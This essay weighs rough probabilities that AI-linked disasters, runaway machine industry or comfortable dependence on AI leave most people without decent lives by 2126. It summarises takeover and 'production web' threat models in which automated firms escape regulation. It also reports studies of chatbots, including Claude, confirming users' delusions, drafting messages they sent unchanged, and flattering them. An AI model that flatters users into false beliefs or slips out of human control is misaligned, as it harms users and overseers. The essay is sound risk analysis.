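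An attacker who breaks into a network is still far from being able to cut off power for a year. In December 2015, hackers attacked three Ukrainian electricity companies and left about 225,000 customers without power. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. To cause a lasting blackout, an attacker would have to physically damage equipment faster than engineers could repair or replace it. To make most of humanity miserable, the attacker would have to do this on many separate grids, which use different equipment and software, and prevent undamaged countries from sending help.

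If an attacker succeeded, food would soon run short. Large cities usually hold enough for days or weeks. Without electricity, people can't pump water or fuel, keep food cold, or pay with cards. The roughly 700 million people who have no electricity at home today would be affected less directly, although many still depend on imported grain, fertiliser and medicine.

The danger could grow as countries rely more on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions share the same models or infrastructure, they may all fail at once. If most electricity companies, ports and farms used one of three AI systems by 2080, a flaw in one system could disable a third of them on the same day, and few people might still know how to run a substation by hand. Countries could avoid this by using several suppliers and practising manual operation, as armies and hospitals already prepare for emergencies.

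### How people recovered from earlier disasters

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351 but left fields, tools and buildings intact. The survivors had more land each, and employers had to compete for workers. Over the next century, the buying power of English labourers' wages roughly doubled, although the population took about two centuries or longer to recover. Even a disaster on this scale didn't leave the survivors' descendants with worse lives. But most medieval households could grow food, which few city dwellers today know how to do.

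Bombing in the Second World War destroyed much of the housing and industry in Germany and Japan, but most of their people survived, including engineers, farmers and officials. By 1946, income per head in both countries had fallen by about half or more, but it passed its pre-war level by the mid-1950s. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein found that most bombed Japanese cities regained their former size relative to other cities within about 15 years.

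Survivors of a global collapse might have neither the intact farms and tools that the Black Death left behind nor the workforce that Germany still had after World War II. They would also have less outside help. After the war, the United States sent food and money to Germany and Japan and bought their exports. A collapse that affected every major economy might leave only a few places, such as Australia, able to help.

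In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2020), Luisa Rodriguez considers disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity. She concludes that even the worst would be very unlikely to lead directly to extinction. The survivors would inherit far more stored food, tools and other supplies than they could use at once, which would give them time to learn to farm.

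Surviving a collapse is easier than living well after it. Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) treats survival and recovery as separate questions, because people could live on for centuries without rebuilding what they had lost. But they could live decently without smartphones or air travel. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies.

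Returning to the living standards of 1800 would not be enough, since about four in ten children then died before five. But people in 1800 didn't know that germs cause disease. Survivors of a modern collapse would know to boil water, keep sewage away from wells and wash their hands before delivering a baby. They could also use clean water, sugar and salt to treat diarrhoea, which still kills hundreds of thousands of young children each year. They could therefore keep many more children alive than people did in 1800, even without much industry.

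Economic growth could then restore decent lives long before output returned to its old level. World output today is about $70 per person per day, after adjusting for local prices. If a collapse in 2050 cut this by 90%, to $7, many people would be destitute, because not all output goes to households and some households would get much less than the average. With growth of 3% a year, output would double in about 23 years and regain its old level in about 78. In 2126, the world would still be slightly poorer than before the collapse, but most people could have been living decently for decades. This depends on steady growth, which many poor countries have gone long periods without.

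### What could keep conditions bad until 2126

Repeated attacks could prevent recovery. Whoever released one pathogen might release another, and copies of a dangerous AI model could survive on many computers. Wages in Europe rose after the Black Death even though plague kept returning for more than three centuries, but nobody was timing and placing those outbreaks to do the most damage. A human attacker would need a working laboratory and supplies, though, which would be hard to maintain after a collapse. AI that could run its own factories and laboratories wouldn't have this problem, but that scenario would be closer to an AI takeover.

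Even without another attack, a much smaller population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", such as a bad harvest or a volcanic eruption, according to the RAND team quoted in The Sociable. A country that loses its crops today can buy food abroad, but an isolated community of survivors might have nobody to buy from.

Lost knowledge could also slow recovery. Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) describes how people in Britain largely stopped using coins, building with mortar and making pottery on a wheel after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century. They lost these skills partly because specialist potters and builders no longer had enough customers, and some of the skills took centuries to return.

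Libraries and computers hold far more knowledge than anyone in Roman Britain had, often in millions of copies. But information alone isn't enough. In the laboratory trial, only 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks in eight weeks, even though they had all the right equipment and could look up almost anything. Survivors would have decades, however, and most of what they needed to learn, such as farming, plumbing and basic nursing, is less demanding than virology.

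Depleted fuel is more likely to delay a second industrial revolution than to prevent decent lives. People can have clean wells and good harvests without a coal industry. Much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach has already been extracted, but in the essay *Out of the Ashes* (2015), Lewis Dartnell thinks industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult but perhaps possible, using charcoal, wind and water power. Survivors would also inherit dams, solar panels, and enormous amounts of already refined steel and copper. A smaller population could make these last a long time.

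Continuing conflict is the most convincing reason to expect lasting misery, because it has already kept some countries poor for generations. Income per head in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is still well below its level in the early 1970s, after decades of misrule and wars that probably killed millions. Afghanistan was at war for most of the four decades before 2021. Both countries could still import medicines and receive food aid, but if armed groups fought over farmland after a global collapse, their victims might have no access to either.

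Even so, most wars end, and most countries that have fought terrible ones don't stay in ruins for half a century. Rwanda's economy regained its former size within about a decade of the 1994 genocide and has grown rapidly since, although its people have little political freedom. For most of humanity in 2126 to live like Congo's poorest people, fighting would have to continue in most of the places where survivors lived. People would have good reasons to stop, because farmers can't plant or harvest much where there is fighting.

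### How likely it is

There seems to be about an 8% chance that, at some time before 2126, a disaster to which AI contributes will leave most living people without decent lives for at least a year. This is in the substantial band (5–20%) and comes from three rough guesses:

| Disaster | Chance before 2126 | Basis for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | About a 15% chance of a war that kills over 10 million people, and a one-in-four chance that it ruins most lives |
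| Pandemic | 3% | A serious human-caused epidemic is likely within a century, but perhaps one in 25 would be bad enough |
| Infrastructure failure | 1% | An attacker would have to do lasting damage to many separate systems |

The 15% figure for nuclear war lies between two forecasts extended to a century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. If the annual risk stayed the same, the chances over a century would be roughly 23% and 5%. Not all of this risk comes from AI, but armies will probably use AI in most of their planning and warning systems well before 2126.

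The chance that most people will still lack decent lives in 2126 is lower, at about 2%. Suppose that the risk is spread evenly over the next 100 years and that survivors usually need 20 years to restore decent conditions. About a fifth of disasters would then happen too late for people to recover by 2126. If one in ten of the earlier disasters also led to misery that lasted until then, the calculation would be:

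8% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 2%

This puts the broad reading in the low band (1–5%). Most of the 2% comes from disasters shortly before 2126, after which people might still recover. Lasting misery after an earlier disaster accounts for only about 0.6%. If survivors usually needed 50 years to recover because nobody could help them, the total would be just under 5%.

On the strict reading, the chance is remote (under 1%), and probably far below that. A disaster would have to leave some people alive but none with a decent life, whether in a village, on an island or in a well-stocked shelter. People with good land, clean water and few neighbours would be the most likely to survive, and also the most likely to live well afterwards.

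## Machine industry makes the Earth unfit for people

Survivors of a collapse would still have fields, rivers and a bearable climate. Machine industry could take these away without a sudden disaster, by growing until it needed the land people live on or made the planet too hot for them. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, tells a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Nobody means any harm, and companies keep selling people cheap goods until late in the story.

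Everyone shares one climate, so this pathway could affect even people who would escape poverty or bad government. But it would leave no decent lives in 2126 only if industry grew enormously on Earth itself, nobody restrained it, and people survived in the resulting conditions.

### The production web

Critch's story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other, because they negotiate and deliver faster than anyone else. Once this group includes mines, builders, power companies and robotic factories, it can make everything it needs without buying from ordinary firms. Critch calls this network the "production web". Its last human workers retire on generous terms.

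Each company aims for something like maximum production in its industry, although its real goals are encoded in software that nobody fully understands. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with no records to follow. Lawsuits fail because competition law mainly addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are a danger, the factories are well defended and supply most of what people need. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

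In one variation, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks keep up by automating, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and grow quickly, until stricter countries loosen theirs. Every variation ends the same way because the cause is competition to produce more, regardless of which company or country takes each step. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company wouldn't be enough.

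*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI kills all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Only one of its five categories is accidental. In the example given for that category, robots win legal rights, take over nearly all work and come to outnumber human voters. Landowners find that solar panels and other equipment for machines earn more than crops. Food runs short, pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the end of farming.

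In this example, fleets of robots join the workforce in 2030, which is almost certainly too early. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But the same thing could happen later, even without robot voters, if the machines' owners could outbid people for farmland.

The weakest step in these stories is the claim that competition leads to ruin. Competition forces a company to produce efficiently, but not to destroy things its owners need, such as drinkable water. A company whose AI did what shareholders wanted could be just as efficient and spend its profits on whatever they liked. But each company may earn a lot while causing only a small share of the damage. Owners of coal power stations, for example, live in the same climate as everyone else, yet they keep burning coal. Governments exist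 partly to solve this kind of problem, so they would have to fail for a long time for these stories to come true.

Oxygen loss is the least plausible of these dangers. Burning all known coal, oil and gas would use up only a few per cent of the oxygen in the air. Heat and the loss of land and water deserve more attention, and how dangerous they are depends on how large machine industry becomes.

### How fast robots could build more robots

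Industrial growth has so far depended on the number of people available to work. If robots could do all physical work, factories could produce more robots, which could build more factories, and that dependence would end.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect industry to grow in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in weeks or days, as some living things do.

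In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using US government tables for 2017 that list what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Binder adds the robots and computer chips that would replace workers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if all its output went into expanding it. With construction delays, output still doubles in well under two years. If people kept half the output for themselves, output would double every 20 months.

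Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without more workers to run them.

Raw materials would slow this growth less than one might expect. Mining is only about 1% of output in the automated economy, so even if it became much more expensive, the rest could keep growing. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold. An economy that ran instead on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

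The early years would be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Denain and Rivière find that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Robots also need precision gears called reducers, and current world output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. That is a tiny number compared with the world's 3.6 billion human workers, but if output then doubled every year, it would pass a billion robots a year within seven or eight years.

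Some jobs might still need people, which could limit growth. Binder replies that if humans had to do one task in 20, they could leave the rest to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a convincing argument about economic growth. But a 20-fold rise in energy use would cause little warming from waste heat, so the need for human workers could keep that warming small until machines learned to do the remaining tasks.

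Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but is very little evidence of how likely it is. People might want much more than they have now without wanting hundreds of times as much steel. Military rivalry is a better reason than consumer demand to expect continued growth, because if industry doubles every year, a country two years ahead of its rival produces four times as much.

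### How much heat the Earth could take

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's fuel warms the engine, the brakes, the tyres and the air, and a computer turns almost all of its electricity into heat. Clean energy doesn't prevent this, since a fusion plant would release heat too. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes waste heat as the physical limit on a fast-growing machine economy that would be hardest to engineer around.

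Humanity's energy use of 20 terawatts comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 watts per square metre of warming from human greenhouse gases, which is almost 70 times as much. Waste heat is therefore negligible today outside large cities.

We can estimate how much it would have to grow to become dangerous:

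warming in degrees ≈ waste heat in watts per square metre ÷ 1.2

The 1.2 is close to the central estimate in the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and it allows for effects such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Ten degrees of warming would therefore take 12 watts per square metre, or 300 times today's energy use. The time to get there depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

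| Annual growth in energy use | Years to 1 degree (30 times today's use) | Years to 10 degrees (300 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 115 | 190 |
| 10% | 36 | 60 |
| 30% | 13 | 22 |
| 100% (doubles every year) | 5 | 8 |

If energy use grew 3% a year, it would be about 19 times today's level in 2126, and waste heat would have warmed the planet by about 0.6 degrees. That would be a nuisance on top of other warming. The danger comes only from growth far faster than the world has ever sustained. If energy use followed Binder's slower start and then doubled every one to two years, it would reach 300 times today's level in roughly 12 to 18 years.

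The estimate of 300 times today's energy use is uncertain, but the dates don't depend on it much. Balbi and Lingam use a simpler formula, which gives about 35 watts per square metre for ten degrees of warming, or nearly 900 times today's use. If energy use grew 30% a year, this higher threshold would delay the warming by only about four years. They warn that their formula probably underestimates warming because it leaves out other changes to the climate. The oceans would absorb some of the heat at first, so temperatures would lag behind energy use by years or decades.

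Ten degrees of warming would be catastrophic for people who live and work outdoors. People cool themselves mainly by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 12 degrees of warming would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, and that a rapid rise of about 6 degrees might be enough to make ecosystems collapse. But people could still live outdoors in northern Canada or Siberia. Others could live in air-conditioned towns, as many people in the Gulf already do in summer, though whether they could afford the cooling would depend on who owned the machines.

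Solar power adds less heat in principle, because most of the sunlight that a panel catches would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect black panels would add about 30% as much heat as fusion or fossil fuels for the same energy. Real panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so on bright desert sand they could add more energy as heat than they supply as electricity. Panels floating on the sea would add very little, because the sea is already dark.

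#### Where today's data centres stand

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. This is about 0.3% of humanity's energy use, and its waste heat warms the Earth by roughly a ten-thousandth of a degree. Data centres can strain a local power grid or water supply, but their heat does not threaten the planet at anything close to their present size.

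*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. The arithmetic is sound, but the 15% comes from the recent growth of data centres, which used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the paper applies it to all energy use. If data centres alone grew at 15% a year, they would take about 83 years to reach 6,000 terawatts, which would cause ten degrees of warming. That would happen in about 2108, still within the century.

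Eighty years of 15% annual growth would be extraordinary. World oil production grew by about 7% a year for most of the century before 1970 and then slowed sharply. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves expect that high energy prices and more efficient chips could slow AI down. A robot economy that builds its own power stations might overcome high energy prices, but today's data centres are poor evidence that it would, because they depend on human builders and paying customers.

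### Competition for land, water and food

Industry could take people's farmland long before it overheated the planet. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night. The world's cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres, so solar farms on all of it would supply 160 terawatts, or eight times today's energy use. Energy use could reach that level in three years if it doubled every year, in eight years if it grew 30% a year, or in 70 years at 3%.

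Solar developers can already outbid wheat farmers for land. A hectare of solar panels generates electricity worth perhaps $26,000 a year, while the wheat from an average hectare sells for around $900. Panels cost far more to install than wheat costs to plant, but solar farms haven't covered most fields mainly because people need only so much electricity. If a machine economy kept growing, its demand for electricity would not have that limit.

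However, the panels could also float at sea or go on deserts and other barren land, which cover about 28 million square kilometres, not counting ice. That is enough land to supply 14 times today's energy use. Nuclear plants need very little land, so an economy that ran on them would reach the heat limit before it ran out of land. To supply 6,000 terawatts, solar farms as spread out as today's would have to cover more than the planet's whole surface. Even if they produced four times as much power per square kilometre, they would cover an area about the size of all the world's land.

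Food prices could hurt people even while plenty of farmland remained. Between 2006 and 2008, world prices of wheat, maize and rice at least doubled at their peaks, partly because the United States was turning a growing share of its maize into fuel for cars. The World Bank estimated that the price rises could push about 100 million people into poverty. No one had meant to take food from them, but drivers in rich countries could pay more for maize than poor families could. If wages also collapse because machines and workers are competing for a fixed amount of land, billions of people could be in the same position.

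Prices fell after 2008, partly because farmers planted more. Machines could increase the supply of food and water even faster. Farming accounts for about 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Replacing all the fresh water they withdraw, for farming and everything else, with desalinated seawater would take about 1.6 terawatts, not counting the power for pumping it inland. Human bodies use about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. If factories could turn electricity into food at 10% efficiency, perhaps by growing edible microbes, feeding everyone would take 8 terawatts. Nobody has done this on anything like that scale, but an economy with 6,000 terawatts could easily spare the power.

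Scarcity of land and water would therefore be a problem mainly for people who couldn't pay and whose governments wouldn't help. Extreme heat is different because even a helpful government couldn't make the outdoors comfortable.

### What could keep the Earth habitable

Governments have solved some global pollution problems. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. They have done much worse with carbon dioxide, because fossil fuels are far more valuable and harder to replace. Waste heat looks more like carbon dioxide, because a country that restrained its industry would lose output and military power while its rivals' heat still warmed it. Binder expects that some country would always allow the robots, and in the interview Forethought published, he discusses why competition makes restraint unstable.

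But countries could avoid the worst outcome and keep growing if they agreed to limit energy use on Earth to 30 times today's level. That would cause about one degree of warming from waste heat and still leave room for great wealth. Satellites could easily detect a country that cheated, because nobody can hide thousands of terawatts of heat. Countries could also reflect about 5% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. This would cancel 12 watts per square metre of heating, but it would also change rainfall and leave plants with slightly less light.

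Industry could keep growing by moving into space. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so nearly all the available energy is elsewhere, and machines in orbit would release most of their heat into space. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch AI data centres. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step, although Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from it. Sending finished goods back to Earth would add little heat, but beaming energy back would warm the planet just as a power station does.

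Once space industry was practical, machine owners who lived on Earth would easily choose to build in space rather than ruin the planet. The dangerous period would come before that, if factories on the ground could double every year while factories in space were still decades away.

AI systems that controlled everything might also spare the Earth because it would take so little of their resources. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, doubts that this protection would last. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), he assumes that early AI systems are fairly kind, that defences catch the dangerous ones, and that an agreement protects the Earth and leaves it some sunlight. He still guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later, and he considers 80 very unrealistic.

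His reason is natural selection. AI systems can copy and modify themselves, and the ones that take more resources will make more copies. Even if only a few take as much as they can at first, their descendants could eventually control most of the solar system. The Earth would then be one of the last untouched sources of material. This could happen quickly because AI systems might go through thousands of years of cultural change in a few years.

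The numbers partly support Arnold. Energy use would equal the Sun's whole output after about 44 more doublings, or 44 years at one doubling a year. At that rate, expanding into space would only postpone competition for the Earth. But by then the Earth would add very little to anyone's resources, and anyone who attacked it would risk a war with every AI system that had an interest in upholding agreements. Arnold accepts that AI systems could prevent the problem by setting up permanent safeguards early, and he says he isn't very confident in his argument. Much of what he fears, such as people dying out or becoming software, also differs from the outcome considered here, because it wouldn't leave living humans with bad lives.

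### How likely it is

This pathway depends on growth that may never happen. I would be surprised if energy use on Earth rose a hundredfold by 2126 under human management, but robots that build robots make such a rise realistic, with perhaps a 30% chance.

Rivalry between countries would speed up growth, while limited demand, tasks that still need people, and the move into space would slow it on Earth.

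If industry could grow that much, perhaps one time in ten nobody would restrain it or move it elsewhere in time. Owners and officials live on the Earth too, and the damage would be easy to see and measure. But governments have been slow to deal with carbon dioxide, and they might have only a decade or two to deal with this. In about half of those cases, most people might be alive but without decent lives, while in the others they would die or live comfortably in cooled towns:

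0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5%

This puts the broad reading near the bottom of the low band (1–5%). The estimate excludes cases in which AI systems or a small group deliberately take control first, although a production web that defended itself against governments would be hard to tell apart from an AI takeover. Someone who agrees with Critch that competition usually defeats regulation might change the one in ten to one in two, which would raise the estimate to 7.5%.

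The damage would also have to last until 2126. Machines produce waste heat only while they run, and once they stopped, the surface would lose most of the extra warmth within decades, much sooner than it would recover from warming caused by carbon dioxide. People could therefore recover from an industrial boom that collapsed in the 2070s, unless it had also ruined the soil or filled the air with greenhouse gases.

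On the strict reading, the chance is remote (under 1%). Heat would reach nearly everyone, but a small amount of power could keep a few thousand people cool, fed and free in shelters. The machines' owners would have strong reasons to build those shelters, and some communities in the far north might not need them. For nobody to have a decent life, the owners would have to lose control of their machines, and the coolest places would have to become as bad as the rest.

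## People live in comfort but depend on AI

Advanced AI could also give people everything they need but leave them little to do or decide. They might stop learning skills that machines have, spend their evenings with chatbots instead of friends, and ask an AI system whom to marry and how to apologise to their mother. Nobody would have to force them, because each step would make life a little easier.

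*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### What people let Claude decide

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

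| What AI could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI backs a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user trusts only its moral guidance |
| Actions | The user often asks it what to do about important matters | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life |

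A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since rating every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Personal topics were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed that relatives or intelligence services were stalking the user. In others, it wrote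 romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and users seemed to send them unchanged.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships because of it. In 0.018%, people had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, and many of them regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted.

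If conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were spread at random, someone who has 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one such conversation that year. More likely, a few vulnerable people have many of them. The study examined each conversation separately, so it doesn't show how they are distributed among people.

To see whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users. And as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have complained about them, leaving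 personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

Users gave these conversations more thumbs up than average, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Those who had acted against their values gave fewer than average. Training an AI to earn good ratings might therefore make the problem worse.

Transcripts can make the harm look smaller or larger than it is. People who follow bad advice may never return to say so, and some never realise it was bad. But someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message may have been thinking about leaving for months. We also don't know how many of these people would otherwise have taken equally bad advice from a friend or an astrologer.

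### Chatbots and loneliness

Trials can show more about cause and effect. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who talked to it for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their initial scores.

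Participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that long conversations made them lonely. The researchers randomly assigned only the topic and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists pre-registered questions about those same comparisons. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

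*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial in which 2,028 adults talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of one AI model that ranged from cold to very friendly. At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet the friendly versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to have an AI companion in future. Friendliness made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. Friendliness caused only a small part of this, roughly one extra case for every 23 people.

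AI that constantly agrees with people may make their friends seem less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to use no AI. People who used the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral AI, but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the agreeable one.

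Other trials are more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, although loneliness also fell over the week among people who didn't use it.

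The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed closely involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had slightly lower wellbeing. But the study was observational, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to chatbots.

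The effects so far are small, and these studies don't suggest that chatbots are making most users miserable. But everyone studied had learned to make friends before AI companions were common, and nobody knows how people would turn out if they talked to agreeable AI from the age of two.

### Skills that people stop practising

The most worrying result about professionals comes from Polish doctors who check the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After they began using AI routinely, the share of examinations without AI in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this as only a hint of lost skill, because the study compared two periods and other things may have changed between them.

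A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Less experienced doctors found sizeable growths in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The rate for experienced doctors stayed between 27% and 28%. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, and several of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

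People who are still learning may have more to lose. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. In the first experiment, those participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. In a larger experiment that fixed a flaw in how the researchers excluded participants, the figures were 71% and 77%. People who had asked the AI for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was gone.

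In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of tools than those without it. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill. Someone who does worse at fractions after 15 minutes with a chatbot hasn't forgotten how to do them.

Losing a skill also isn't always bad for people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The skills that matter most for a decent life are those people need to run their own lives, such as judging whom to trust or settling a quarrel, and none of these trials tested those skills.

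### Losing work without losing income

People who lose their jobs usually lose income too, so it is hard to tell which loss hurts more. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), a study of an Austrian village whose factory had closed, found that people borrowed about half as many library books as before, despite having far more time to read. But they were also very poor, which may have contributed to the decline.

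Later research suggests that losing work hurts even when income is taken into account. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) followed the same Germans over several years and found that lost income explained only a small part of unemployed people's unhappiness. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Work improved wellbeing much more than money alone, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

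Lottery winners, by contrast, gain money without having to lose their work. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But most winners in Sweden keep working, so this shows that money helps but doesn't show that people thrive without work.

Shame seems to explain much of the misery of unemployment. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their days and incomes had hardly changed. Others no longer expected them to work, and if machines did all the work, nobody would expect it of anyone. But work still helped people in the refugee camps, where joblessness was already normal, perhaps because they had so little else to do. People in a rich society would have far more choice of what to do.

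### Is a comfortable, dependent life decent?

Such a life easily passes the material test. We can use Helliwell and colleagues' equation again to estimate whether people would still rate their lives above 4. The median country averages 5.94. Suppose everyone there loses a full point from having no work, which is about how much unemployment typically lowers ratings. If the share of people with someone to count on also fell by 40 percentage points, the average would drop by another 1.1, to about 3.8. But a 25-fold rise in income would add almost a point, bringing the average back to about 4.8. This rough calculation suggests that the average would fall below 4 only if most people lost both work and friends without becoming much richer.

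People disagree about whether a decent life requires having a say in how it is run. On one view, people who are satisfied and free to change their minds live decently, whoever plans their day. Those who hold this view can point out that people have always relied on parents, priests and doctors, and that many would happily let someone else handle their taxes and family disputes. They can also argue that it would be arrogant to tell such people that their contentment doesn't count.

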